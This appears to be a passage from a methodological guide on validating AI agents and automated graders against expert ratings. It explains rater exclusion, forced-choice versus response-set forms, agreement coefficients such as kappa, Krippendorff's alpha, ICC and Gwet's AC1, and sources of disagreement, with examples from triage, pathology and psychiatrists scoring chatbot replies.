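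The change in the whole panel's verdict is weaker evidence than it looks, because a larger share of the remaining panel used the Go/No-Go scale, which produced high means. Of the officers who had given overall verdicts, 36 of the 50 with the Go/No-Go scale remained, but only 49 of the 125 with a Likert scale. If every group's mean had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the panel's two failing means from 0.636 to about 0.685 and from 0.654 to about 0.705, both above the pass mark. The four group means also changed for other reasons, but they came from two groups that had shrunk to 16 and 10 officers.

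Some of the excluded officers may also have had good reasons for their answers. One answered only 16 of the 159 questions because he felt the simulation didn't give him enough information, which could be a fair criticism of the test. An officer who gave good marks to most subtasks but failed the squad overall might have seen one mistake that would have got everyone killed. Goerger and colleagues themselves propose letting experts give some parts more weight than others.

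Removing the 97 officers cut the average deviation from the answer key by about half, which is a good argument for excluding them if the key is right. But when experts disagree about the standard, the key is just another opinion. A validator should write the exclusion rules before collecting ratings and report the results with and without the excluded raters. Otherwise, the validator could easily turn a fail into a pass by finding reasons to exclude the strictest raters.

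### Forced choice and response sets

Most rating forms use forced choice, in which the expert picks one answer. The alternative is a *response set*, in which the expert marks every answer they consider reasonable. The difference matters for the patient with a 7% risk, because a doctor who would send the patient might also consider it reasonable to keep the patient at home.

Suppose two large groups of doctors rate this case. In Group 1, half the doctors find both actions reasonable, and 80% of those pick "send" when they have to choose. In Group 2, nobody finds both reasonable.

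| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "send" is reasonable | 30% | 70% |
| Only "home" is reasonable | 20% | 30% |
| Both are reasonable | 50% | 0% |
| Pick "send" under forced choice | 70% | 70% |
| Accept "home" in a response set | 70% | 30% |

The two groups' forced choices are identical, but most of Group 1 would accept an agent that kept the patient at home and most of Group 2 would not.

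Guerdan and colleagues describe this with a model of how a rating comes about. Each rater has a stable response set, which contains the options they would consistently endorse if they did the task carefully. A lapse of attention can change the set they actually report. If they have to pick one option, they then choose from that set. For a single case, the model is

*O* = *F* *E* θ

Here θ lists the share of raters with each stable set, *E* gives the probabilities that a lapse turns one set into another, *F* gives the probabilities of picking each option from a given set, and *O* is the resulting distribution of forced choices. In Group 1, with no lapses, the share picking "send" is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7. The researchers prove that, even without lapses, *O* alone does not determine θ unless the form has a separate option for every possible set. Here, adding "either is reasonable" to "send"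 and "home" would be enough.

Their main concern is validating automated graders, which are language models that rate an agent's output in place of a person. Developers usually choose the grader that agrees most often with the experts' majority answer. Suppose one grader's ratings match Group 1's views, but it picks "home" whenever both actions are reasonable. It gets no credit for the patient at 7%, because the majority picked "send". A second grader that rates "home" as unacceptable gets full credit, and would then fail agents for choosing "home", which 70% of the doctors accept.

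The first version of the work tested five language models as graders of toxic comments. The existing human ratings were forced choices, so the researchers had to assume what share of the raters who hadn't picked "toxic" would also have accepted that label. When they assumed 20% or less, the usual method chose the best grader. When they assumed 30%, it chose a grader that matched the human decision on 55% of the comments, compared with 84% for the best grader. That version reported a loss of up to 34% from using the usual method. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine language models and reports a loss of up to 31%. Both figures are worst cases, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact size of the loss.

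In the simulations, careless ratings affected the choice of grader less than forced choice did, even when raters made errors 30% of the time, because the errors lowered the quality of the human ratings for all the graders alike. Better wording also saved money, because one rating per item on a form with an option for every response set worked as well as three on a form without one.

To test an agent, researchers can ask each expert to mark every acceptable action and then the preferred one. The extra question takes little time, and the unmarked actions show what the expert rejects, which demonstrations do not. A rater in a hurry can mark every action, so the form needs to define "acceptable", and the pilot should include a few actions that every expert ought to reject.

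### When experts may confer

Campbell and Bolton want several experts to reach their judgments independently before anyone compares or combines them. They warn against BOGSAT, a "bunch of guys sitting around a table". If the most senior expert speaks first, the validator won't know what the others would have answered alone.

Discussion after independent rating can improve the judgments. Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,813 photographs separately, on a scale from no disease to the most severe stage. The specialists then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus. The final grade differed from the initial majority grade on 113 photographs and was more severe on 97 of them. Of the 210 photographs with a final grade of moderate or worse, the majority had initially graded 25 below moderate, including 22 as free of disease. Individually,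 the specialists had graded between 74% and 82% of the 210 as moderate or worse.

Agreement among the three specialists rose to 100%, but only because the procedure required it. The way the grades changed is better evidence, because the final grades did not always match the majority grades, as they would have if the specialists had simply given in to the majority. Many disputes were also about things a colleague could point to, such as a tiny bulge in a blood vessel or a speck of dust on the lens that looked like one.

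Other disputes were about definitions, for example whether numerous hemorrhages made a case moderate or severe. The specialists settled these by agreeing on more precise boundaries than the traditional ones, and said afterward that they had been more precise than in everyday practice. An agent that fails by this standard might still do what most clinics do. The researchers also scored each specialist against the consensus that the three had reached together, so the scores can't show that the consensus was correct. Krause and colleagues suggest comparing the results of different panels, which would at least show how much the consensus depends on who is on the panel.

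In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) designed a discussion with less pressure to agree. Crowd workers first decided on their own whether a product review was sarcastic, or whether a sentence stated a certain relation between a person and a place. The researchers then formed groups of three with one dissenter each. The groups discussed the case in writing under invented names. After two rounds, each worker gave a final answer privately and could choose "irresolvable" instead of either label.

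The workers' explanations predicted which cases they would settle. The odds of agreement were almost nine times lower when everyone in a group called the case subjective than when nobody did. Fuzzy definitions and contradictory evidence also made agreement less likely. Groups were more likely to agree when one member wrote much more than another, perhaps because someone had a convincing argument or because someone else gave up. Schaekermann and colleagues also cite jury research in which members who had to be unanimous changed their minds more often and were more confident in the verdict, so confidence after a discussion is poor evidence that the discussion worked.

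Live discussion can make raters much more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. *Cicero* (2019) reports that it raised crowd workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on a task of finding relations in text, compared with 6.8 points for earlier systems with more limited exchanges. Crowd workers have more to learn from each other than senior specialists do, so the gain for an expert panel may be smaller.

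Discussion should help the triage panel if Doctor C has overlooked an abnormal heart trace. But if all three doctors have seen the same evidence and differ only in their thresholds, discussion might produce a compromise at 5%. The record would then show three doctors in agreement, and an agent that followed Doctor C's original rule would look simply wrong.

The experts should therefore rate every case independently first, and the validator should lock those ratings before any discussion starts. After discussing a case, each expert can rate it again in private. They can leave the disagreement unresolved, and they have a line to explain any change. Keeping both sets of ratings lets the validator see whether an expert changed their mind because of a missed fact or for no stated reason.

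Discussion takes a lot of expert time, so most projects have time to discuss only some cases. The validator should choose these cases by how far the experts disagreed, without looking at the agent's answers. If the panel reconsiders only the cases that the agent got wrong, the agent's score can go up but never down.

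## Measuring how far experts agree

Once several experts have independently rated the same cases, a validator can measure how far their ratings agree. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, cite a comparison of 43 agreement measures for unordered categories alone. A few measures are enough for most validations, but they can give very different values for the same ratings.

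### Agreement and chance

Suppose two experts review the same 100 transcripts of an agent's work and pass or fail each one.

| | Expert 2 passes | Expert 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 passes | 86 | 6 |
| Expert 1 fails | 6 | 2 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of cases to which both experts gave the same label. Here it is 88%, but of the 14 transcripts that at least one expert marked as a fail, both experts marked only 2 as fails. This matters if the test is meant to catch bad behavior, because the experts mostly disagree about which behavior is bad.

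Raw agreement is high because each expert passes 92% of the transcripts. If they had passed that many without reading any, they would both have passed 84.6% (0.92 × 0.92) and both failed 0.6%, for a total agreement of 85.3%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the experts got from this chance level toward perfect agreement:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the transcripts, kappa is (0.880 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.18. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

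Even 0.18 is a rough estimate. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) advises reporting a confidence interval with every coefficient, and the standard formula gives an interval of about −0.1 to 0.5 here. Because the experts agreed on only two failures, 100 transcripts are too few to tell whether their ideas of failure are moderately similar or have nothing in common.

### A coefficient for each design

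Cohen's kappa suits studies in which the same two experts sort every case into unordered categories. It estimates chance agreement from how often each expert uses each category, and Hayes and Krippendorff object that this can produce a higher score when experts disagree systematically. For example, *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) reanalyzes the diagnoses of two neurologists who sorted the records of 149 patients in Winnipeg into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. One neurologist called 56% of the cases certain and the other 30%, and they chose the same class for 43%.

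Because the neurologists' labeling habits differ, the agreement expected by chance under Cohen's formula is only 28%, which gives a kappa of 0.21. Calculating chance from their pooled labels raises the expected agreement to 31% and lowers the coefficient to 0.18. The difference is small but in the wrong direction, because taking the neurologists' different habits as given raises their score.

*Fleiss' kappa* uses pooled labels and extends to three or more experts. Different experts can rate different cases, as long as every case gets the same number of ratings. If a case has *m* ratings, and *n*ⱼ of them are in category *j*, the agreement on that case is the share of pairs of ratings that match:

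*P*ᵢ = Σ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / [*m*(*m* − 1)]

*P*ₒ is the average of this over all cases, and *P*ₑ is the sum of the squared shares of the categories. The rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

The three doctors with thresholds of 2%, 5% and 10% all agree on the patients with risks of 1% and 12%, but only one of the three pairs of doctors agrees on each of the patients at 3% and 7%, so *P*ₒ is 0.67. The doctors send patients to hospital in 6 of their 12 decisions, so *P*ₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.33. If they instead saw ten patients at 1%, ten at 12%, and one each at 3% and 7%, kappa would rise to 0.88 with the same thresholds. A coefficient describes a panel's agreement on a particular set of cases, so a validator who uses mostly easy cases will get a high value.

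*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same case, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the data, whichever cases they belong to. The validator chooses how to measure disagreement. For unordered categories it is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't. For numerical scores it is the squared difference. For ordered categories it depends on how many ratings lie between the two.

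Alpha works with any number of experts and with missing ratings, so it suits a panel that rates some cases together and divides up the rest. Cases with a single rating drop out of the calculation. Hayes and Krippendorff explain that for two raters with unordered categories and no missing ratings, alpha approaches Scott's pi, an older coefficient that pools the labels. James mistakenly writes that it equals Cohen's kappa in this case. For the neurologists, alpha is therefore 0.18, not 0.21.

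The choice of distance measure can matter more than the choice of coefficient. Hayes and Krippendorff give an example in which five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha is 0.76 if the points are treated as ordered and 0.48 if they are treated as unordered, because most of the disagreements were between neighboring points. For two raters using a five-point scale, ordinary kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5, while *weighted kappa* gives partial credit for ratings that are close.

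### When one expert is stricter

Suppose one expert gives four outputs the scores 4, 4, 5 and 5, and another gives the same outputs 2, 2, 3 and 3. The correlation between their scores is 1, the highest possible, because the scores rise and fall together. But the second expert's score is always 2 points lower, so the squared difference is 4 for every output and *D*ₒ is 4. The average squared difference over all 28 pairs that the eight scores can form is 2.86, so alpha is 1 − 4/2.86, or −0.40.

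Alpha is negative here only because the second expert was consistently stricter, scoring every item two points lower than the first. If the second expert added two points to every score, alpha would be 1. The negative value therefore doesn't show that the experts were careless or held opposite views.

The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) can separate these two aspects of agreement. It suits numerical scores, and it divides their variance into a part that comes from differences between the cases (*v*c), a part from differences in strictness between the raters (*v*r), and a remainder (*v*e). When the same experts rate every case, it has two main versions:

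absolute agreement = *v*c / (*v*c + *v*r + *v*e)

consistency = *v*c / (*v*c + *v*e)

For the eight scores, *v*c is 1/3, *v*r is 2 and *v*e is 0, so consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 0.14. Absolute agreement is above zero because this model takes into account that both experts ranked the outputs in the same order. Alpha treats the experts as interchangeable, so it counts the whole gap between them as disagreement.

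A validator who uses a fixed pass mark needs absolute agreement. With a pass mark of 3.5, the first expert would pass all four outputs and the second would fail them all. Consistency is enough if every expert scores every agent and the validator only needs to know which agent is best.

James also describes a one-way ICC, which is appropriate when different experts rate different cases but doesn't separate differences in strictness from other disagreement. Separate formulas give the reliability of one expert's score and of the average of several. Averaging the two experts' scores above would raise absolute agreement from 0.14 to 0.25. Readers can't interpret a reported ICC unless the paper names the version.

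Negative values also occur in practice. Caban reports that the ICCs for psychiatrists who scored AI replies to people with mental health problems ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and that one alpha was −0.203. Differences in strictness may explain part of the low agreement, but determining how much would require analyzing the individual ratings.

### When failures are rare

The most common complaint about kappa is that it drops when one category is rare, even if the experts are equally accurate. Suppose two experts, judging independently, each recognize 90% of bad transcripts and 90% of good ones. They agree on 82% of transcripts regardless of how many are bad, but kappa is 0.64 if half the transcripts are bad and only 0.25 if 5% are.

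*High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots the same effect for raters of various accuracies and finds that it becomes evident once more than 60% of cases are positive. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* compares two sets of readings of 46 X-ray images. Two rheumatologists agree on 38 images in each set, but kappa is 0.63 in the set where 37% of the images show that the disease has progressed and lower in the set where 80% do.

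*Gwet's AC1* is a popular alternative that avoids the drop. For pass/fail ratings, it estimates chance agreement as 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of cases that the experts fail. This estimate gets smaller as failures become rarer, while kappa's gets larger. *Bennett's S* assumes that every category is equally likely. The table shows the results for the 100 transcripts.

| Coefficient | Agreement expected by chance | Result |
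|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Not estimated | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Bennett's S | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.85 | 0.18 |

S is flawed because it rises when the form includes categories that nobody uses, as Hayes and Krippendorff point out. Adding a "borderline" box that both experts ignored would raise S from 0.76 to 0.82.

AC1 is harder to dismiss. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* favors it partly because its values are closer to raw agreement, though that is a strange reason to prefer a coefficient meant to correct raw agreement for chance. When four pairs of raters diagnosed schizoid personality disorder, they agreed on 88 to 100% of cases. The lowest kappa was 0.57, and AC1 for the same pair was 0.76.

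Suppose instead that both experts had passed 88 transcripts and each had failed six that the other passed. AC1 would still be 0.86, but kappa would fall to −0.06. AC1 is close to useless here for a validator who wants to know whether experts recognize the same failures. Vach and Gerke, in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, also object to replacing kappa with AC1, because the two coefficients compare observed agreement with conceptually different things.

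Kappa's drop also reflects the fact that "fail" labels are less trustworthy when failures are rare. When half the transcripts are bad, 90% of the failures that each 90%-accurate expert reports are real. When 5% are bad, only about a third are, because most of the reported failures are mistakes about good transcripts. A lower coefficient is a reasonable way to express this, but it doesn't show that these experts are worse than a panel that got a higher kappa on a more even mix of cases.

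Validators can avoid much of this argument by publishing the four counts along with the coefficient. Readers can then calculate agreement on each verdict separately. The two experts gave 16 "fail" verdicts between them, of which 4 matched the other expert's verdict (25%), and 184 "pass" verdicts, of which 172 matched (93%). A validator can also add transcripts that are likely to be bad, which gives the experts more failures to judge. Kappa then describes their agreement on this selection and may overstate their agreement on the agent's ordinary work.

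### Where 0.40, 0.67 and 0.80 come from

Researchers often judge a coefficient by whether it exceeds 0.40, 0.67 or 0.80. The 0.40 threshold comes from Landis and Koch, who called a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They wanted consistent terms for describing how far the two neurologists agreed, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary".

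The labels that "The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data" assigns to kappa values mean little, because they can change with how the diagnoses are grouped. In the paper's own example, the neurologists' kappa for the Winnipeg patients is 0.21, which is only "fair". Merging "certain" with "probable" and "possible" with "doubtful" raises the kappa for the same judgments to 0.41, which is "moderate".

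The thresholds of 0.667 and 0.80 come from Krippendorff's advice on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and other media. As Caban summarizes it, an alpha of 0.80 is enough for reliable conclusions, and 0.667 is the minimum for tentative ones. Caban adapts these for AI agents, with 0.67 for exploratory tests, 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that decide whether to deploy an agent. It makes sense to require more reliability when more is at stake, but an alpha of 0.80 does not correspond to a particular rate of wrong decisions.

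A threshold for one coefficient also doesn't carry over to another. The experts who reviewed the 100 transcripts would meet a threshold of 0.80 on AC1 but miss one of 0.40 on kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* therefore warns against using the Landis and Koch labels for AC1. The comparison of personality disorder diagnoses used those labels for AC1, which changed one pair of raters' agreement from "moderate" to "substantial" without any change in their diagnoses.

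*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* takes the more sensible view that good agreement depends on what the assessment is for. In Hayes and Krippendorff's method, which can put this into practice, the researcher chooses a minimum alpha, then estimates the probability that the true alpha is below it by recalculating alpha on thousands of random resamples of the ratings. For the newspaper articles, the 95% interval was 0.71 to 0.81. The probability of a true alpha below 0.70 was about 1%, and the probability of one below 0.80 was about 95%, so the ratings would be adequate for a purpose that requires 0.70 but not for one that requires 0.80.

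Hayes and Krippendorff also dismiss the common test of whether agreement is significantly better than chance, because agreement can easily exceed chance while the ratings are still too unreliable to use.

Fixed thresholds also encourage validators to raise the agreement score in the easiest way. A validator who has to reach 0.80 could add easy cases or drop the strictest expert. Caban worries that the proposed thresholds might become boxes to tick.

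### What evaluations of agents report

Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and related topics from 2022 to 2026 and reported that 26 gave no chance-corrected agreement statistic. By Caban's own count, the correct number is 31, because 26 papers gave no agreement statistic at all and another five gave only raw agreement.

These figures don't show how common the omission is in the field. Caban picked the papers to cover different kinds of failure, and defined three of the nine groups partly by how their papers were expected to report agreement. Five papers, including James's guide, didn't collect any ratings of their own. Other papers describe benchmarks such as tau2-bench, where a program does the scoring, so there is no agreement between raters to report.

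Caban coded every paper, and three language models did the same independently. The four coders agreed well on which coefficient a paper reported (alpha 0.83) but much less on whether it suited the study's design (0.54). This makes Caban's broader claim less secure. He estimated that about 80% of the papers used an unsuitable or incomplete statistic or reported none, but the four coders' individual figures ranged from 61% to 84%. Between 8 and 10% of the quotations that the models gave as evidence did not appear in the papers. The count of papers with no statistic is more trustworthy because anyone can check it by looking for a coefficient in the text.

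Some of the surveyed papers report how well their human annotators agreed. In one by Gurram, two human annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.84. A grader that searched the agent's answer for the expected text had a kappa of 0.05 with either annotator, and a language model had a kappa of 0.57. Without the figure for human agreement, readers wouldn't know whether 0.57 was close to the best they could expect.

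Measured agreement between experts was very low on the lung cancer research task in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*. Two experts scored 21 research plans and analyses on a seven-point scale without knowing how each was produced. Nine came from AI models working alone and 12 from agents that could use a package of research procedures supplied by the researchers' company. The absolute-agreement ICC for overall quality was −0.15 for a single expert and −0.36 for the average of both. An ICC estimate can fall below zero when experts differ more over the same output than the outputs differ from one another, even though the share of variance it estimates can't be negative.

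The experts' scores were still fairly close, differing by an average of 0.67 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that the outputs may have been too similar in quality for the experts to tell them apart reliably, although poor calibration or an unclear rating form could also explain the result. Both ICC and kappa depend on real differences between cases, so an ICC has the same weakness here as kappa does when failures are rare.

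The agents with the package scored 0.39 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.04 to 0.90, so the package may have helped a lot or not at all. Comparing the 0.39-point difference with the 0.67-point gap between the experts isn't a proper test, because some of the experts' errors cancel out over 21 outputs.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reported much more reassuring agreement in *GDPval*, which tests AI models on work from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Each grader's score was 1 if they preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders was 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a tie against a clear preference counted as half agreement. On this measure, agreement averaged 70.8% among the human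 graders and 65.7% between an automated grader and the human graders.

Neither figure is corrected for chance. Patwardhan and colleagues write that kappa and alpha are less directly applicable because the scores are ordered, but weighted kappa and the ordinal version of alpha are designed for such scores. Two graders who scored at random, with the same overall preferences, would agree at least 50% of the time on this measure. The experts' chance-corrected agreement is therefore at most (0.708 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.42, and the automated grader's is about 0.31 with the same baseline. The grader achieved only about three-quarters of the experts' improvement over chance, although the paper describes it as only 5% below them.

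Agreement is also hard to compare across models without a correction for chance. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about the least capable models, and explain that these models' work is easier to distinguish from a human's and less likely to win. But some of the extra agreement would appear even if graders chose without looking at the work. Two graders who each picked the human's work at random 90% of the time, and never declared a tie, would agree in 82% of comparisons.

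## Finding out why experts disagree

An agreement coefficient shows how much experts disagree, but the remedy depends on why they disagree. If the experts were tired, the validator should collect more ratings. If they lacked a fact about the case, the validator should supply it. If they hold different standards, more ratings or facts won't make them agree, and someone has to choose one standard or accept several.

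### Six explanations and how to tell them apart

The table lists common reasons for disagreement, each with an observation that would support it.

| Explanation | Supporting observation |
|---|---|
| Carelessness or a passing mood | The same expert answers differently when the case comes up again |
| Missing context | Experts agree more once they all get the same additional facts |
| Vague criterion | Experts agree more once the validator rewrites or splits the question |
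| Borderline case | Experts disagree mostly about cases near the line between two categories |
| Strictness | One expert's average is lower than the others' across the same cases |
| Rival standards | The disagreement survives all these changes, and each expert can explain their rule |

Several of these reasons can apply at once. Doctors A, B and C differ in strictness because they hold rival standards, and their disagreement shows up only on patients between 2% and 10%. The observations still help rule out some reasons. If Doctor C keeps the 7% patient at home twice, a month apart, carelessness is an unlikely reason.

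Interviews are weak evidence on their own, because experts can come up with a good reason for a careless rating afterward. A rule that an expert states in an interview is much better evidence if it predicts how that expert will rate new cases.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) offers terms for some of these differences. It calls unwanted variability in judgments "noise" and the average error "bias". *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the types of noise. *Level noise* is the difference between experts' average judgments. *Pattern noise* is the difference in how experts react to particular cases, beyond what their averages explain. Some pattern noise is stable, and the rest is *occasion noise*, which comes from passing influences such as fatigue.

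Dlugos and colleagues illustrate stable pattern noise with a doctor who once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer and now sends every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram, an image of the heart's arteries. It is occasion noise if the same doctor is running late and tells the next patient it's just a muscle strain.

Organizations can measure noise by giving many people the same cases and comparing their independent answers, which Kahneman and Sibony call a "noise audit". In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes an investment firm whose analysts all valued the same company from the same data. Two analysts' valuations differed by 44% on average, far more than the firm's leaders had expected.

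An audit with one rating per expert and case can't separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise. Repeat ratings can. For pass/fail judgments, the calculation is short:

share of disagreement due to occasion noise = *w* / *b*

Here *w* is how often one expert gives different answers to the same case on two occasions, and *b* is how often two experts give different answers to it. This works because the variance of a pass/fail label is half the chance that two independent labels differ. If two experts disagree on 20% of cases and each expert reverses 10% of their own answers, half of the disagreement is occasion noise. The three doctors never reverse themselves, so none of their disagreement is occasion noise.

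Reversals of one's own earlier judgment can be common among senior experts. Dlugos and colleagues describe a study by Rutkow in which surgeons judged the same 19 test cases at different times. In 12 of the cases, at least 20% of the answers changed.

The types of noise are easy to confuse. In one study, some physicians ordered many interventions and others few, regardless of the case. Dlugos and colleagues classify this as stable pattern noise, but by their own definitions it is level noise.

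A more serious problem is that pass/fail ratings can make differences in strictness look like pattern noise. In the earlier example, three doctors see 22 chest pain patients and disagree about only two. Doctor A sends 12 to hospital, Doctor B 11 and Doctor C 10. The differences between these totals account for only 7% of the variance in the doctors' decisions about the same patients. The other 93% would count as pattern noise, although the doctors differ only in strictness.

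The noise types also don't show whether a difference is legitimate. Sibony says in the interview that if two doctors give different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong. That is reasonable for a diagnosis, but Doctors A and C disagree about a threshold. Calling that disagreement noise assumes that at least one of them should change their threshold.

### Borderline cases in breast pathology

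Breast biopsies are useful for studying borderline cases because pathologists have to divide a continuous range of cell changes into a few categories. In one US study, 115 pathologists each diagnosed 60 biopsies from a single slide per case, and a panel of three specialists set the reference diagnoses. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) notes that the pathologists matched the reference 75.3% of the time overall but only 48% for atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer).

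Another study, *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), had pathologists read 60 specimens twice, at least nine months apart. The table combines the first study's results with the rereading rates that *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites.

| Diagnosis | Matched the reference panel | Matched their own earlier reading |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 92% |
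| Cancer cells confined to the milk ducts | 84% | 84% |
| Atypia | 48% | 53% |

The two columns make different comparisons, so the difference between their figures means little. But when pathologists reread slides showing atypia, almost half of their diagnoses changed. Differences between schools of pathology can't explain this, because each pathologist was disagreeing with their own earlier diagnosis. Near the boundary between categories, a slightly different impression of the same slide is enough to change the diagnosis.

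Experience explains only some of the errors. Pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the panel's reference diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five.

The overall agreement rate of 75.3% also depends heavily on the choice of cases. The researchers deliberately included many difficult biopsies, and 30% of the test cases were atypia. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* reports that 92.3% of diagnoses would match the reference in an ordinary mix of biopsies. This rate is higher only because fewer of the slides are borderline. A validator should therefore report disagreement on clear and borderline cases separately.

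### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot responses

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, a study led by researchers at Stanford, makes the best-developed argument that experts disagree because they hold rival standards. Four language models each answered 90 invented messages from users with problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. Three psychiatrists, who didn't know which model had written what, scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

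The table shows the absolute-agreement ICC for a single rater, Krippendorff's alpha, and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
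| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Reliability was poor on every factor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would raise the ICC to between 0.22 and 0.56, which is still low for a safety test. The low ICCs may be partly due to the responses being similar in quality, since most scores were high and the ICC falls when the rated items differ little. But that similarity can't explain why Rater C's average score for boundaries was 1.69 points below Rater A's.

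The researchers interpret the negative alpha for boundaries as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others systematically scored it low, but the positive ICC makes this unlikely. Alpha can also be negative just because one expert is much stricter, as in the earlier example of two experts two points apart. The three raters' average scores for boundaries have a variance of about 0.82. Rater A's scores ranged from 3 to 5 with a variance of about 0.5, and Rater C's varied no more than that. Unless Rater B's scores were extremely scattered, differences in strictness account for more than half of the variance on this factor.

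The researchers also point out that when Rater A gave a 4 for boundaries, Rater C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. This adds little, because Rater C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses.

#### The direction of the harm scales

The paper gives conflicting descriptions of the two harm scales. In the results discussion, the researchers write that higher scores mean more potential harm. They conclude that Rater C, who gave the highest harm scores, found the responses more dangerous and less helpful than the other raters did. But in the scoring guide, a 1 for severity means that death or irreversible harm is likely, and a 5 means no foreseeable harm. The rating screen displayed these descriptions next to each response, so the psychiatrists presumably followed them.

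If so, Rater C saw the least harm of the three and Rater B the most. Rater C thought the responses were nearly harmless but lacked warmth and clear disclaimers. That view is coherent, but it isn't the one the paper attributes to Rater C. It also means Rater C wasn't simply the strictest. Rater C gave the lowest average on five factors and the highest on two, so an overall average hides most of what was distinctive about these ratings.

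#### Suicide and self-harm

The researchers measured disagreement as the average distance of the three scores from their mean, and they reported that it was highest on the most safety-critical responses.

| Risk in the response | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Supporting suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Supporting self-harm | 0.566 |
| Colluding with delusions | 0.564 |
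| Five other risks | 0.469 to 0.495 |
| Punishing ADHD behaviors | 0.461 |

Hallucinations had the highest figure, though it was only negligibly higher than the figure for suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD was 0.137 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.024 to 0.256. The researchers report a p-value of 0.022, but there were 45 possible pairs of risks to compare, and correcting for that would make the result much less convincing. Better evidence is that seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm.

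Disagreement also varied with the model that wrote the response. On boundaries, the average distance was 0.92 for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Grok-4, the next highest. A panel that is reliable on one agent may therefore not be reliable on another.

#### What the psychiatrists said

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A's main concern was whether a response could hurt someone. Rater B worried that a safe but cold response would make the user close the chat and never try again. Rater C emphasized culture and the many things a chatbot can't know about a user's life.

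The raters' views on boundaries fit their scores well. Rater C gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few did. Rater A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

The interviews also support a more ordinary explanation, that the raters lacked context about the user. Rater B said that the same response could be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and that two raters might imagine different people. A validator could test this explanation by adding a short description of the user. If the psychiatrists then agreed more, their clinical philosophies would not have been the only cause of their disagreement.

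Some of the scores may also reflect a rater's general impression of the response. Scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so the psychiatrists hardly distinguished between them. A response can be warm without mentioning that it comes from an AI, but Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.05 for Rater C's.

### Is the disagreement irreducible?

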